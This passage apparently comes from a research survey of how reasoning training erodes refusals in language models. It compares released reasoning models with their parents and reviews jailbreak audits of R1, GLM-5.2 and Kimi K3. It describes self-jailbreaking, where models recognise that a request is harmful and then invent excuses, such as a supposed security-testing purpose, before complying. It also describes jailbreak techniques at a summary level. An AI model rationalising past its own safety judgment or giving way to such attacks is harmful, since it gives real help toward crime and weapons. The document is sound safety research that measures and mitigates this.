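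The design also needs a good refusal test. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a suitable one, used on a small Qwen instruct model after SFT on 2,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The test has 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts. A language model judges the responses, because matching refusal phrases undercounts refusals once fine-tuning has changed a model's style. Training uses five random seeds, and every variant within a seed trains on the same problems. Adding a GRPO variant would turn this into a small version of the matched experiment.

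Related evidence comes from the opposite problem, the reasoning loss that safety training causes. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses matched data to compare safety training on text the model generates as it learns (on-policy) with training on fixed examples. The on-policy version balanced safety and reasoning better, by 8.85 points for the smallest R1 student. Since this method is a form of distillation, on-policy text seems to help even outside reinforcement learning.

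Chen and colleagues have come close to running the matched experiment. They trained instruct models with GRPO, with SFT on another model's answers, and with both one-time and repeated sampling, all on the same prompts, and tested every model on harmful requests. They did not include long reasoning traces or a long run on hard mathematics, and they reported only the average of the two safety scores. Reporting the scores separately would need no new training.

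## Comparisons of released reasoning models with the models they were built from

Few controlled training runs measure refusal, and most of those are small, so the evidence for a large safety loss comes mainly from tests of released reasoning models. Yong and Bach gave the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to nine such models and to the models they treat as the parents. Every parent gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the prompts, while the reasoning models gave them to between 60 and 95 per cent.

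Yong and Bach's lenient scoring, which counts even vague advice as harmful, probably explains little of the gap. When they looked closely at one model, s1.1-7B, about nine in ten of the harmful replies they examined scored 3 out of 5, the mark for an accurate outline with some specific details. It is harder to say whether the gap reflects a loss of safety, because that depends on the model each one was built from.

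### The parents of the nine models

The paper's appendix lists each model's parent and type of training. Some entries give only a family name, such as "Qwen3", which could mean a base or an instruct model. One of these is UniReason, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its developers, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), name Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* The last column of the table adds this detail and what DeepSeek and Nvidia say about their own models.

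| Reasoning model | Parent as listed | Training as listed | Actual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT | Instruct model |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen | SFT | Probably not an instruct model |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | Llama-3.1 | SFT | Probably not an instruct model |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 3.8 billion | Phi-4-mini | SFT and RL | Version unclear |
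| rStar-Coder-Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3 | Unknown | Version unclear |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Instruct | RL | Model already distilled from R1 |
| UniReason, 14 billion | Qwen3 | RL | Base model |

If every supposed parent model had an ASR under 5 per cent, Yong and Bach probably used instruct models throughout, including for UniReason and the two students distilled from R1. Base models rarely refuse so reliably. Those tested by Cho and colleagues and by Latif and colleagues answered a quarter or more of the prompts harmfully. For UniReason and the two R1 students, part of the gap would therefore come from refusals that the reasoning model had never learned.

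The result for the smallest model is open to doubt for a different reason. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights gave unsafe answers to nearly half of their prompts even with thinking off. They used different prompts and a different judge, but their finding is still hard to reconcile with a rate under 5 per cent for the same model.

The three s1.1 models are the only clear cases in these comparisons where the parent model refused harmful requests and the reasoning model built from it was much less safe. All three come from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning examples. Phi-4-mini-reasoning may be a fourth case, but its training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

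Yong and Bach describe UniReason and Nemotron as trained only by reinforcement learning, and use them as evidence that the problem appears under different kinds of training. Neither model's results can show that reinforcement learning removed refusals. UniReason was built from a base model with no refusal training, so its high ASR would be expected if reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches a base model few refusals, as the Olmo 3 mathematics model also suggested. Nemotron started from a distilled model, and distillation could account for its whole gap, since the two larger R1 students in the same test already had ASRs of at least 60 per cent. The survey is therefore strong evidence about reasoning SFT but almost none about reasoning RL.

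### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Yong and Bach's main interest is in how the reasoning models come to answer. Asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B first wrote that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and gave the plan. Nothing in the request mentioned security work. Yong and Bach sorted the excuses in such self-jailbreaking into six kinds:

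- the user has a harmless purpose
- the situation is hypothetical
- answering could do some good
- the act may be legal somewhere
- the answer is for education
- the request is for a story

In 100 traces that they classified by hand, from five of the models, the first three kinds were among the most common.

They used GPT-5 to find the excuses, and checked it by labelling 250 traces (nearly 8,300 sentences) themselves. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged as containing an excuse, 93.9 per cent did, and it found 93.0 per cent of the traces that contained one. It was a little less accurate at picking out the exact sentences, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 89.7 per cent. The check doesn't cover the harm ratings, also from GPT-5, on which the ASR depends.

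GPT-5 found excuses in the reasoning traces behind 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The excuses it missed are too few to account for the rest, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms must be at work.

Yong and Bach argue that the models can still identify harmful requests. In more than 85 per cent of the traces with an excuse, the model also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. They then added a question to each StrongREJECT prompt, asking whether it was safe or unsafe, and three reasoning models answered "unsafe" 95 to 99 per cent of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100 per cent. A fair test would include harmless prompts that look harmful. The question also directs the model to consider safety, which an ordinary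 user's request does not.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much the same pattern as Yong and Bach and give it almost the same name. Reasoning models recognised the risk in 94.2 per cent of harmful requests, yet 52.3 per cent of their answers were still hazardous. They also sorted failures on about 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. In most of the five models, the most common failure was deciding that harmful content is acceptable if it comes with a warning, a category missing from Yong and Bach's list. This made up 46 to 53 per cent of cases, and a harmless reading of the user's purpose made up 36 to 48 per cent. These appear to be shares of the failures, not of all prompts, because the same paper reports an attack success rate of 38.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak. A trace that plans an answer with a warning at the end may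 contain no excuse in Yong and Bach's sense, so warnings could account for some of the harmful answers that their detector left unexplained.

The excuses did not come directly from the training examples. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the 1,000 examples behind s1.1. They also added excuse sentences written by s1.1-7B to the harmful prompts and tested these on the parent of s1.1-7B and four other safety-trained models. The excuses raised the ASR of these models too, so the parent was already open to such arguments. Reasoning training may have added the practice of writing at length before answering, which gives the model the chance to produce excuses.

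### From the excuse to the answer

To test whether excuses cause harmful answers, Yong and Bach measured how the internal state of s1.1-7B shifts as it reasons. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Yong and Bach ran the Qwen parent on 100 questions from XSTest under five pairs of opposite system prompts, for example one telling it always to help and one telling it always to decline. The difference between the average activations under the two instructions gives a direction for compliance. Pairs of instructions to classify requests as harmful or as harmless give, in the same way, a direction for perceived harm. At layer *l*, the score is

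$$\text{score}_l=\frac{\langle h_l,\,v_l\rangle}{\|V\|}$$

where *h_l* is the activation at the last token of a sentence, *v_l* is the direction at that layer, and *V* joins the directions from all layers into one vector. Dividing by its length makes the layers comparable. A rising compliance score means that the model's state is moving towards the one it had when told to help.

At the end of the prompt, s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than its parent, mainly in the later layers, so part of the change occurs before the model starts reasoning. This fits the explanation that training creates a habit of answering at least as well as the explanation that the model is misled by justifications in its own reasoning.

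The excuses then move the scores further. Yong and Bach took 102 traces they had annotated by hand. Wherever GPT-5 marked a sentence as an excuse, they stopped the model and made it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer marked it as one. They left everything before the sentence unchanged. The table gives the average change in each score from before the sentence to after it.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
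|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | 3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |

Because the earlier text is identical, this is good evidence that the excuse itself shifts the model's state. Each of the six kinds of excuse moved both scores in the same direction. But the published result covers only the internal scores. To show that excuses cause harmful answers, Yong and Bach would have to let the model continue from the rewritten sentence and report how often it refused.

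Their steering experiment does measure the answers. After the model wrote an excuse, they added a multiple of the perceived-harm direction to the activations at every layer for each later token, *h* ← *h* + *αv*. Almost all the replies had been harmful, but refusals became more common as *α* rose from 0.1 to 0.35. Subtracting the compliance direction also produced refusals. The model can therefore still refuse after writing an excuse, but this doesn't show that a fall in perceived harm caused the original answer, since pushing hard enough towards "this is harmful" might make a model refuse almost anything. Applying the same steering to harmless requests would help to settle this.

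Yong and Bach also acknowledge that the level of the perceived-harm score depends on which tokens they use to compute the direction. Before reasoning begins, the StrongREJECT prompts appear to register as safe in both s1.1-7B and its parent if the direction comes from the model's response tokens, but as highly unsafe if it comes from the prompt tokens. The score falls at each excuse either way, so its changes are more trustworthy than its levels.

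In the most revealing experiment, Yong and Bach prevented the loss of safety by retraining s1.1-7B from its parent model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 safety examples. In each safety example, a model recalls a usage policy, reasons about the request and declines. They retrained a Llama model of 8 billion weights in the same way. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama | With 50 safety examples |
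|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| StrongREJECT, with the start of the reply supplied by the attacker | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

Scores on MATH500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, did not fall. For Llama, using all 1,000 safety examples worked little better than using 50, with an ASR of 7.8 per cent on StrongREJECT and 21.4 per cent on WildJailbreak. Adding more plain harmful requests apparently gives little extra protection against disguised ones. Yong and Bach did not test for over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing harmless requests.

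In about 37 per cent of its safe replies, the repaired model still wrote an excuse in the trace before refusing. An excuse is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer, and the fall in the compliance score after the safety examples looks like the more important of the two changes. Yong and Bach contrast self-jailbreaking with forgetting because the models still recognise harm, but their repair fits a forgetting account quite well. A handful of safety examples preserved refusals during training that otherwise removed them, much as a few examples restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments with ordinary fine-tuning.

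### Distilled models beside their chat versions

*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares each of four distilled models with the chat model it was built from. These chat models are documented instruct models, which removes the main doubt about Yong and Bach's survey. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not. The table gives the share of prompts refused, including a run in which Zhao and colleagues inserted the end-of-thinking marker straight after the prompt so that the model answered without a reasoning trace.

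| Reasoning model | StrongREJECT, parent | StrongREJECT, reasoning model | StrongREJECT, thinking skipped | WildJailbreak, parent | WildJailbreak, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 79.8% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 88.5% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 99.2% | 19.5% | 28.3% |

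On plain harmful requests, refusals fell by 46 to 58 points in three models and by only 6.5 points in the fourth. The cause of the smaller fall is uncertain because the four models differ in size, training data and starting model. One possible cause is the training data. DeepSeek trained its student models on general writing, questions and translation as well as reasoning, while s1.1 learned only from 1,000 reasoning examples. General examples may help a model keep its ordinary conversational behaviour, including some of its caution, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

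The jailbreak results provide little evidence about whether safety was lost, because the parent models refused so few jailbreaks to begin with. The 70-billion-parameter model refused more than its parent did.

Cho and colleagues tested two of the same pairs with different prompts, a plain text format and a different judge, the HarmBench classifier. For s1.1-32B, harmful answers rose by 40 points in their test and refusals fell by 46 in Zhao and colleagues', while Yong and Bach's ranges imply a gap of at least 55. s1.1 therefore lost most of its refusals in three quite different set-ups. The results for OpenThinker-32B are much less consistent, with harmful answers up by 18 points in Cho and colleagues' test and refusals down by 49 in Zhao and colleagues'. Part of the difference may come from replies that neither refuse nor help much.

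Safety results for the R1-distilled Llama-70B also vary between studies. One study, using GPT-4o as the judge, found that the model refused 89.2 per cent of StrongREJECT prompts. The SafeChain audit by Jiang and colleagues found that only 60.0 per cent of its replies to a small StrongREJECT subset were safe. The safe share should be higher than the refusal rate, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. The difference may come from the judge, which was Llama-Guard in the audit, or from the prompts and sampling. Both studies found the model less safe than its instruct parent, but they disagree about whether the loss is small or large.

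Zhao and colleagues' runs without a trace also test the explanation based on excuses, which predicts that models should recover nearly all their lost safety when the trace is removed. OpenThinker-32B recovered 87 per cent of its loss on StrongREJECT and OpenThinker-7B recovered 73 per cent, but s1.1-32B recovered only 34 per cent. Yong and Bach took nearly all their evidence about mechanisms from the s1.1 family, though they studied the 7B model rather than the 32B. They cite Jiang and colleagues' finding that skipping the trace makes models safer as support for their account, but it supports the account more for some models than for others.

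Even if skipping the thinking step fully restored a model's refusal rate, the result would be ambiguous. With thinking skipped, the R1-distilled Llama-70B refused 89.1 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts, while its parent had refused 19.5 per cent, so the higher rate can't be a return to old behaviour. Skipping thinking also cut the model's score on IFEval from 75.6 to 63.2 and on a hard general-knowledge test from 71.6 to 41.2. A model that has learned always to think first may respond oddly, and perhaps with excessive caution, when it can't. Zhao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal with thinking skipped.

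Reasoning traces were also longer on the StrongREJECT prompts where a distilled model did worse than its parent. OpenThinker-7B's traces averaged about 2,410 tokens on those prompts, compared with 1,420 on the prompts where it did better. This may only mean that planning an answer takes more text than refusing.

### Which stage caused the gap

The four distilled models have known parents and differ from them only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the gap between each model and its parent can reasonably be attributed to reasoning SFT as a whole. The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. Zhao and colleagues include two models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but say that any change in the models' general abilities is difficult to assess without intermediate checkpoints. R1 started from a base model, and they list no parent for QwQ.

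By their figures, QwQ refused 95.0 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts, the same share as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. UniReason and Nemotron, which Yong and Bach describe as trained only by reinforcement learning, gave harmful answers at least 60 per cent of the time. Without a comparison with each model's parent, the first result could be misread as proof that large-scale reinforcement learning leaves refusals intact, and the second as proof of the opposite. The whole contrast could instead come from whether each model was taught to refuse, and at what stage.

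One further test would need little or no new training. DeepSeek has released a 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from R1, the same size as the model Nvidia started Nemotron from. Running Yong and Bach's test on that student would show how much of Nemotron's gap is due to distillation and how much to reinforcement learning. It would be the first of these comparisons to isolate reinforcement learning on a released model with a documented parent.

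Huan and colleagues trained UniReason with GRPO and no KL penalty for 140 steps, about 1.1 million sampled answers. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on a teacher's solutions to the same 47,000 problems. The two models were almost equally good at mathematics, scoring 55.7 and 52.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, up from 13.0. On IFEval, the reinforcement learning model scored 70.0, close to the base model's 69.2, while the supervised one fell to 42.3. Yong and Bach tested only the reinforcement learning version on harmful requests. Testing both copies and the base model would compare the two methods at nearly equal accuracy, which Cho and colleagues' models did not allow. A base model has few refusals to lose, so the result would mostly show which method leaves a model more willing to help with harm. Measuring a loss of refusals would require repeating both runs from Qwen3's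 instruct version.

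## Refusing less often versus giving more useful harmful answers

Most refusal tests count how many harmful requests a model answers. Reasoning training can also make the harmful answers more detailed or more often correct, which this count misses. For example, a model that has become better at chemistry may write a better recipe for a poison even if it refuses as often as before.

### Compliance rate and quality

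The expected harm of a model's reply to a harmful request is the product of two factors:

$$H = c \times q$$

Here *c* is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model tries to answer, and *q* is the average quality of those answers, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully competent help). An average StrongREJECT score has this form, but it measures quality by how specific and convincing the answers are, and a convincing answer can be wrong.

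Suppose two developers train reasoning models from the same parent model. One, Lax, answers twice as many harmful requests as the parent, but its answers are no more useful. The other, Skilled, answers as many as the parent did, but its answers are twice as useful.

| Model | Compliance rate | Quality | Expected harm | After retraining to 5% compliance | When a jailbreak defeats every refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
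| Parent | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Lax | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Skilled | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Lax, which refuses less often, and Skilled, which gives more useful harmful answers, are equally harmful at first. Retraining the refusals makes Lax as safe as the parent model would be after the same retraining, but Skilled is then twice as harmful as Lax. A jailbreak that bypasses the refusals exposes the full difference in how useful their harmful answers are.

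The ASR can't reliably distinguish the two models. Skilled would score no worse than its parent if the judge counted every attempt to help, but it could score higher if the judge counted only answers above some level of quality, even though it refuses as often as before.

A weak model can also look safe because it fails at the task. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests in which one part of a larger task called for harmful content. Qwen2.5-14B supplied the content in 22 per cent of cases and Qwen3-14B in 80 per cent. Without worked examples, the earlier Qwen generations mostly failed the task or supplied harmless text instead. After one completed example, Qwen2.5-14B supplied harmful content in 96 per cent of cases. The example also gave the model harmful text to imitate, so we can't tell from the increase how much of the earlier failure came from not understanding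 the task.

### The 2025 assessment of DeepSeek-R1

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both factors in R1, V3, the 70-billion-weight student distilled from R1, the Llama-3.3-70B model that student was built from, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The first four columns of figures give the share of replies that GPT-4o judged safe. The last gives a score from 0 to 5 for skill at phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up information or running malicious software.

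| Model | AirBench (5,694 prompts on laws and company policies) | Cyberattack requests (377) | Misuse of a code interpreter (500) | Phishing conversations (200) | Phishing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% | 1.61 |
| R1 student, 70B | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 1.96 |
| V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 2.17 |
| R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 2.89 |
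| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 0.15 |

The student gave fewer safe replies than its parent in all four tests, by 4 to 27 points, so reasoning SFT raised its compliance. Results are mixed when R1 is compared with its sibling V3.

The phishing test separates the two factors best. Each model tried to deceive a second language model that played the victim, and Llama 3.3 graded its persuasion, rapport and argumentation. R1 and V3 both attacked in every conversation, so the gap between their scores of 2.17 and 2.89 comes entirely from the quality of their attacks. Llama attacked in 96 per cent of conversations and the student in all of them. If conversations without an attack scored zero, attacking in every conversation would have raised Llama's score only from 1.61 to about 1.68, so the student's higher score of 1.96 must come mostly from more skilful attacks.

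On the same assumption, o3-mini scored low because it refused, not because it lacked skill. It attacked in about ten of its 200 conversations, and an overall average of 0.15 would mean that those ten averaged about 3, close to R1's level. Ten conversations are too few for a firm estimate, and Zhou and colleagues do not consider o3-mini's score comparable with the others.

For AirBench, Zhou and colleagues measured quality with two reward models. They compared Llama with the student and V3 with R1, using only prompts that both models in a pair had answered unsafely. This restriction is sensible because a model that starts answering more requests may answer the new ones badly, which would lower its average even if its answers to the old ones had improved. In both pairs the reasoning model's harmful answers scored higher for helpfulness, and they describe these answers as more detailed and better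 structured.

The two reasoning models wrote harmful answers that other language models, acting as reward models, rated as more helpful. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that stronger reasoning makes a model's unsafe answers more harmful, because reward models may favour length and neat structure, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

The higher quality of R1's harmful answers also doesn't settle which model is more harmful overall. On AirBench, R1 gave unsafe answers to 48.4 per cent of prompts and V3 to 61.2 per cent. R1's harmful answers would have to be about 26 per cent more useful than V3's for the two models' total harm to match. Reward scores can rank answers, but they have no true zero, so they can't establish whether R1's were that much more useful. For the student and Llama, both the rate of unsafe answers and their usefulness rose, so expected harm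 rose too.

None of this isolates the effect of reasoning RL, since the student had only SFT and R1 had both SFT and RL. Cho and colleagues' RL runs on instruct models improved reasoning too little to show whether better reasoning makes harmful answers more useful.

### Later audits of R1 and other open models

Early audits of R1 mostly measured compliance. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent R1 50 common jailbreak prompts, and it failed to block any of them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1 on 200 HarmBench requests and scored the answers with Llama-Guard. R1 often gave harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. A more technically skilled model can give much more useful help with weapons or cybercrime, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure that difference.

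The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested R1, its update R1-0528 and the later V3.1 in September 2025. It found that R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful output in 95 to 100 per cent of tests with public jailbreaks.

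With compliance that close to its ceiling, only the quality of harmful answers has much room to rise. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI scored R1 at 16.7 per cent, R1-0528 at 35.5 and V3.1 at 40.0. These scores are only a proxy for how useful a model's harmful answers are. If the proxy is fair, the harm someone with a working jailbreak could do roughly doubled from R1 to R1-0528, while compliance barely moved.

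CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) scores the two factors separately. Graders marked whether each reply fully complied and what percentage of the keywords relevant to the request it contained. GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download, refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models and gave more detail. CAISI says the biology test doesn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the more detailed answers were correct.

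The American models also ran with their developers' external filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The comparison therefore reflects what users would encounter in practice, but it can't show how much refusal training each model's weights had retained.

The wording of a request greatly affects how often a model complies. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop software exploits without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

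A less capable model can therefore be more dangerous. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also found that it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance. In the formula, Kimi K3 has a lower *q* but a *c* near 1, and a stronger model that nearly always refuses may well have a smaller product.

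### What each remedy can change

Refusal training changes how often a model complies with harmful requests, and lost refusals are fairly easy to restore. Yong and Bach prevented most of the loss with only 50 safety examples. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a safety reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model's safety score on AirBench rose, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose slightly.

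Developers want this result, but the added capability is still there whenever a refusal fails. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, yet kept nearly all its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding once an attack got past its refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro, audited later in the same series, complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, could still defeat its refusals almost completely. For these models, the ASR on plain requests is close to zero and is a poor guide to the harm a determined attacker could do with them.

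Some attacks reduce the quality of a model's answers as they raise compliance. CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal inside reasoning models could raise harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and that the models lost some of their general ability. When an attack lowers quality, multiplying the compliance rate under attack by the quality measured without it will overstate the harm.

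Developers can also train models to fail less severely. OpenAI's safe-completion method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), teaches a model to redirect a risky request or answer it in general terms, without the concrete harmful detail. The paper compares the severity of unsafe responses in two pairs of models, including o3 and a reasoning version of GPT-5. In both pairs, a larger share of the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were of low or negligible severity, and a smaller share were moderate or high. The method also reduced the rate of unsafe responses. However, it changes how the model answers and leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights.

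Which remedy matters more depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can add filters and repair a known jailbreak. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the refusals, and the risk then depends mostly on the quality of the answers. Refusal training is also weaker in open models to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model overall refused nearly all. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead in capability by only about four months. CAISI (2026), using different tests, estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

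### Better reasoning as a defence

Better reasoning might also lower the compliance rate, because a model that reasons about a disguised harmful request may recognise it. Some of Zhou and colleagues' results support this. On the jailbreaks in the WildGuard set, the ASR was 84.6 per cent for V3 and 73.9 for R1, and 82.1 for Llama and 74.6 for its distilled student. They write that distillation weakened safety in every test, but the student was safer than Llama on these jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues also found the student safer than Llama on WildJailbreak.

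In one prompt, a supposed historian asked for comments denying major world events for a book. R1 reasoned in its trace that this could mean Holocaust denial and declined. V3 wrote comments that called the moon landing a hoax and the Rwandan genocide exaggerated.

The reasoning models answered nearly all of the harmless XSTest prompts, so they did not get these results by refusing everything. R1 complied fully with 96.0 per cent and the student with 94.8 per cent, slightly below V3 at 98.0 and Llama at 96.8. R1's advantage over V3 may still come more from its training than from its reasoning, since DeepSeek rewarded safe answers in the last part of R1's reinforcement learning. That doesn't explain the student's results, because the student had no reinforcement learning of its own.

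Results for models whose thinking can be turned on or off show the opposite. Mao and colleagues gave 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to three sizes of Qwen3 and used Llama-Guard to judge the answers. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4 to 41.4 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3 to 35.6 in the 14-billion one and from 30.9 to 41.5 in the 32-billion one. Because the weights stay the same, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of thinking than comparing R1 with V3, though it covers only one family of models. The largest model had the biggest increase, so greater capability did not make its thinking safer.

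Models are also much worse at recognising a harmful aim when they have to infer it from information spread across a text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models responded safely to 100 per cent of harmful requests that appeared word for word in a short prompt. When they had to combine scattered pieces of information to see the same kind of aim, the rate fell to between 52 and 60 per cent, depending on the reasoning required. The gap appeared in models both with and without reasoning training, so that training need not be its cause. Still, reasoning models showed the gap on a task where their ability to draw inferences should have helped them most.

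## What developers disclose in system cards and technical reports

DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that better reasoning makes harmful plans more practical to carry out, and that users can jailbreak a public model or fine-tune away its safety training. Most large developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card or model card, usually comparing it with the model it replaces. Some of these comparisons show more harmful answers from the newer model, some show fewer, and many show no clear change. Hardly any can measure the effect of reasoning RL, because the two models differ in many other ways.

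### DeepSeek-R1 against V3

DeepSeek tested R1 and the related model V3 with and without an external filter. The filter compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends matching conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the reply. The results without the filter show how the weights behave on their own.

DeepSeek's main test has 1,120 questions: 20 in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, plus their English translations. GPT-4o labelled every reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels agreed with people's on more than 95 per cent of a sample. Without the filter, V3 gave unsafe replies to 17.6 per cent of the questions and R1 to 25.2 per cent. This gap of 7.6 points is larger than the 5 or so that chance could explain, even if each translation counts as a repeat of its original. The two models had similar rates for discrimination (20.3 per cent for V3 and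 19.7 for R1), but R1's rate was much higher for illegal behaviour (28.9 per cent against 17.3) and for harm to people (32.5 against 17.5). R1 also refused less often (5.6 per cent against 8.1).

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the model as handling questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well. That fits the results with the filter on, when R1's unsafe rate for these questions is 6.6 per cent. Without the filter, the rate is 28.9 per cent, the highest of the six models compared, although the American models' figures reflect any filters their developers use.

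The gap between V3 and R1 was much wider when DeepSeek combined its questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The unsafe rate rose to 36.4 per cent for V3 and 85.9 per cent for R1, though R1's rate was 4.3 per cent with the filter on. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning models depend more on external filters and advises anyone who hosts R1 to add one. Zhou and colleagues tested a different set of jailbreaks and found that R1 gave fewer harmful answers than V3, so even the direction of the gap depends on the attack.

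In DeepSeek's HarmBench tests, V3 responded safely to 67.0 per cent of the prompts. R1 did so on 58.0 per cent when its reasoning trace was hidden and 35.0 per cent when the trace was visible. DeepSeek had trained R1 with a safety reward based on the whole response, including the trace, and a helpfulness reward based only on the final answer. After 400 steps with that safety reward, many of R1's traces were still unsafe on this test.

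DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright, since the model will write out song lyrics on request. Copyright may explain much of the low score, and on the other five public benchmarks R1 and V3 average almost the same (96.1 and 96.4 per cent). But it can't explain the rise in unsafe replies about illegal behaviour in DeepSeek's own test, where intellectual property is a separate category.

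DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages, making 9,330 in all, and gave 5 points for a safe reply, 4 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe one. V3 earned 75.3 per cent of the possible points and R1 74.2 per cent. On the same scale, V3 scored about 80.8 per cent in Chinese and English, and R1 about 73.7 per cent. V3 seems to be less safe in other languages than in those two, while R1 is about equally safe in all of them, so the gap between the models shrinks from 7 points to 1.

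V3 and R1 share a base model, but V3 went through its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so none of these results can show whether R1 became less likely to refuse during training or never learned to refuse as often as V3.

### OpenAI, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that reasoning training makes its models safer because reasoning lets them follow its safety policies and resist attempts to get around them. GPT-5 includes a fast model, gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. On four groups of jailbreak prompts, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 99.5 to 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 to 99.5 per cent for o3. The fast model scored within 0.7 percentage points of GPT-4o on each group.

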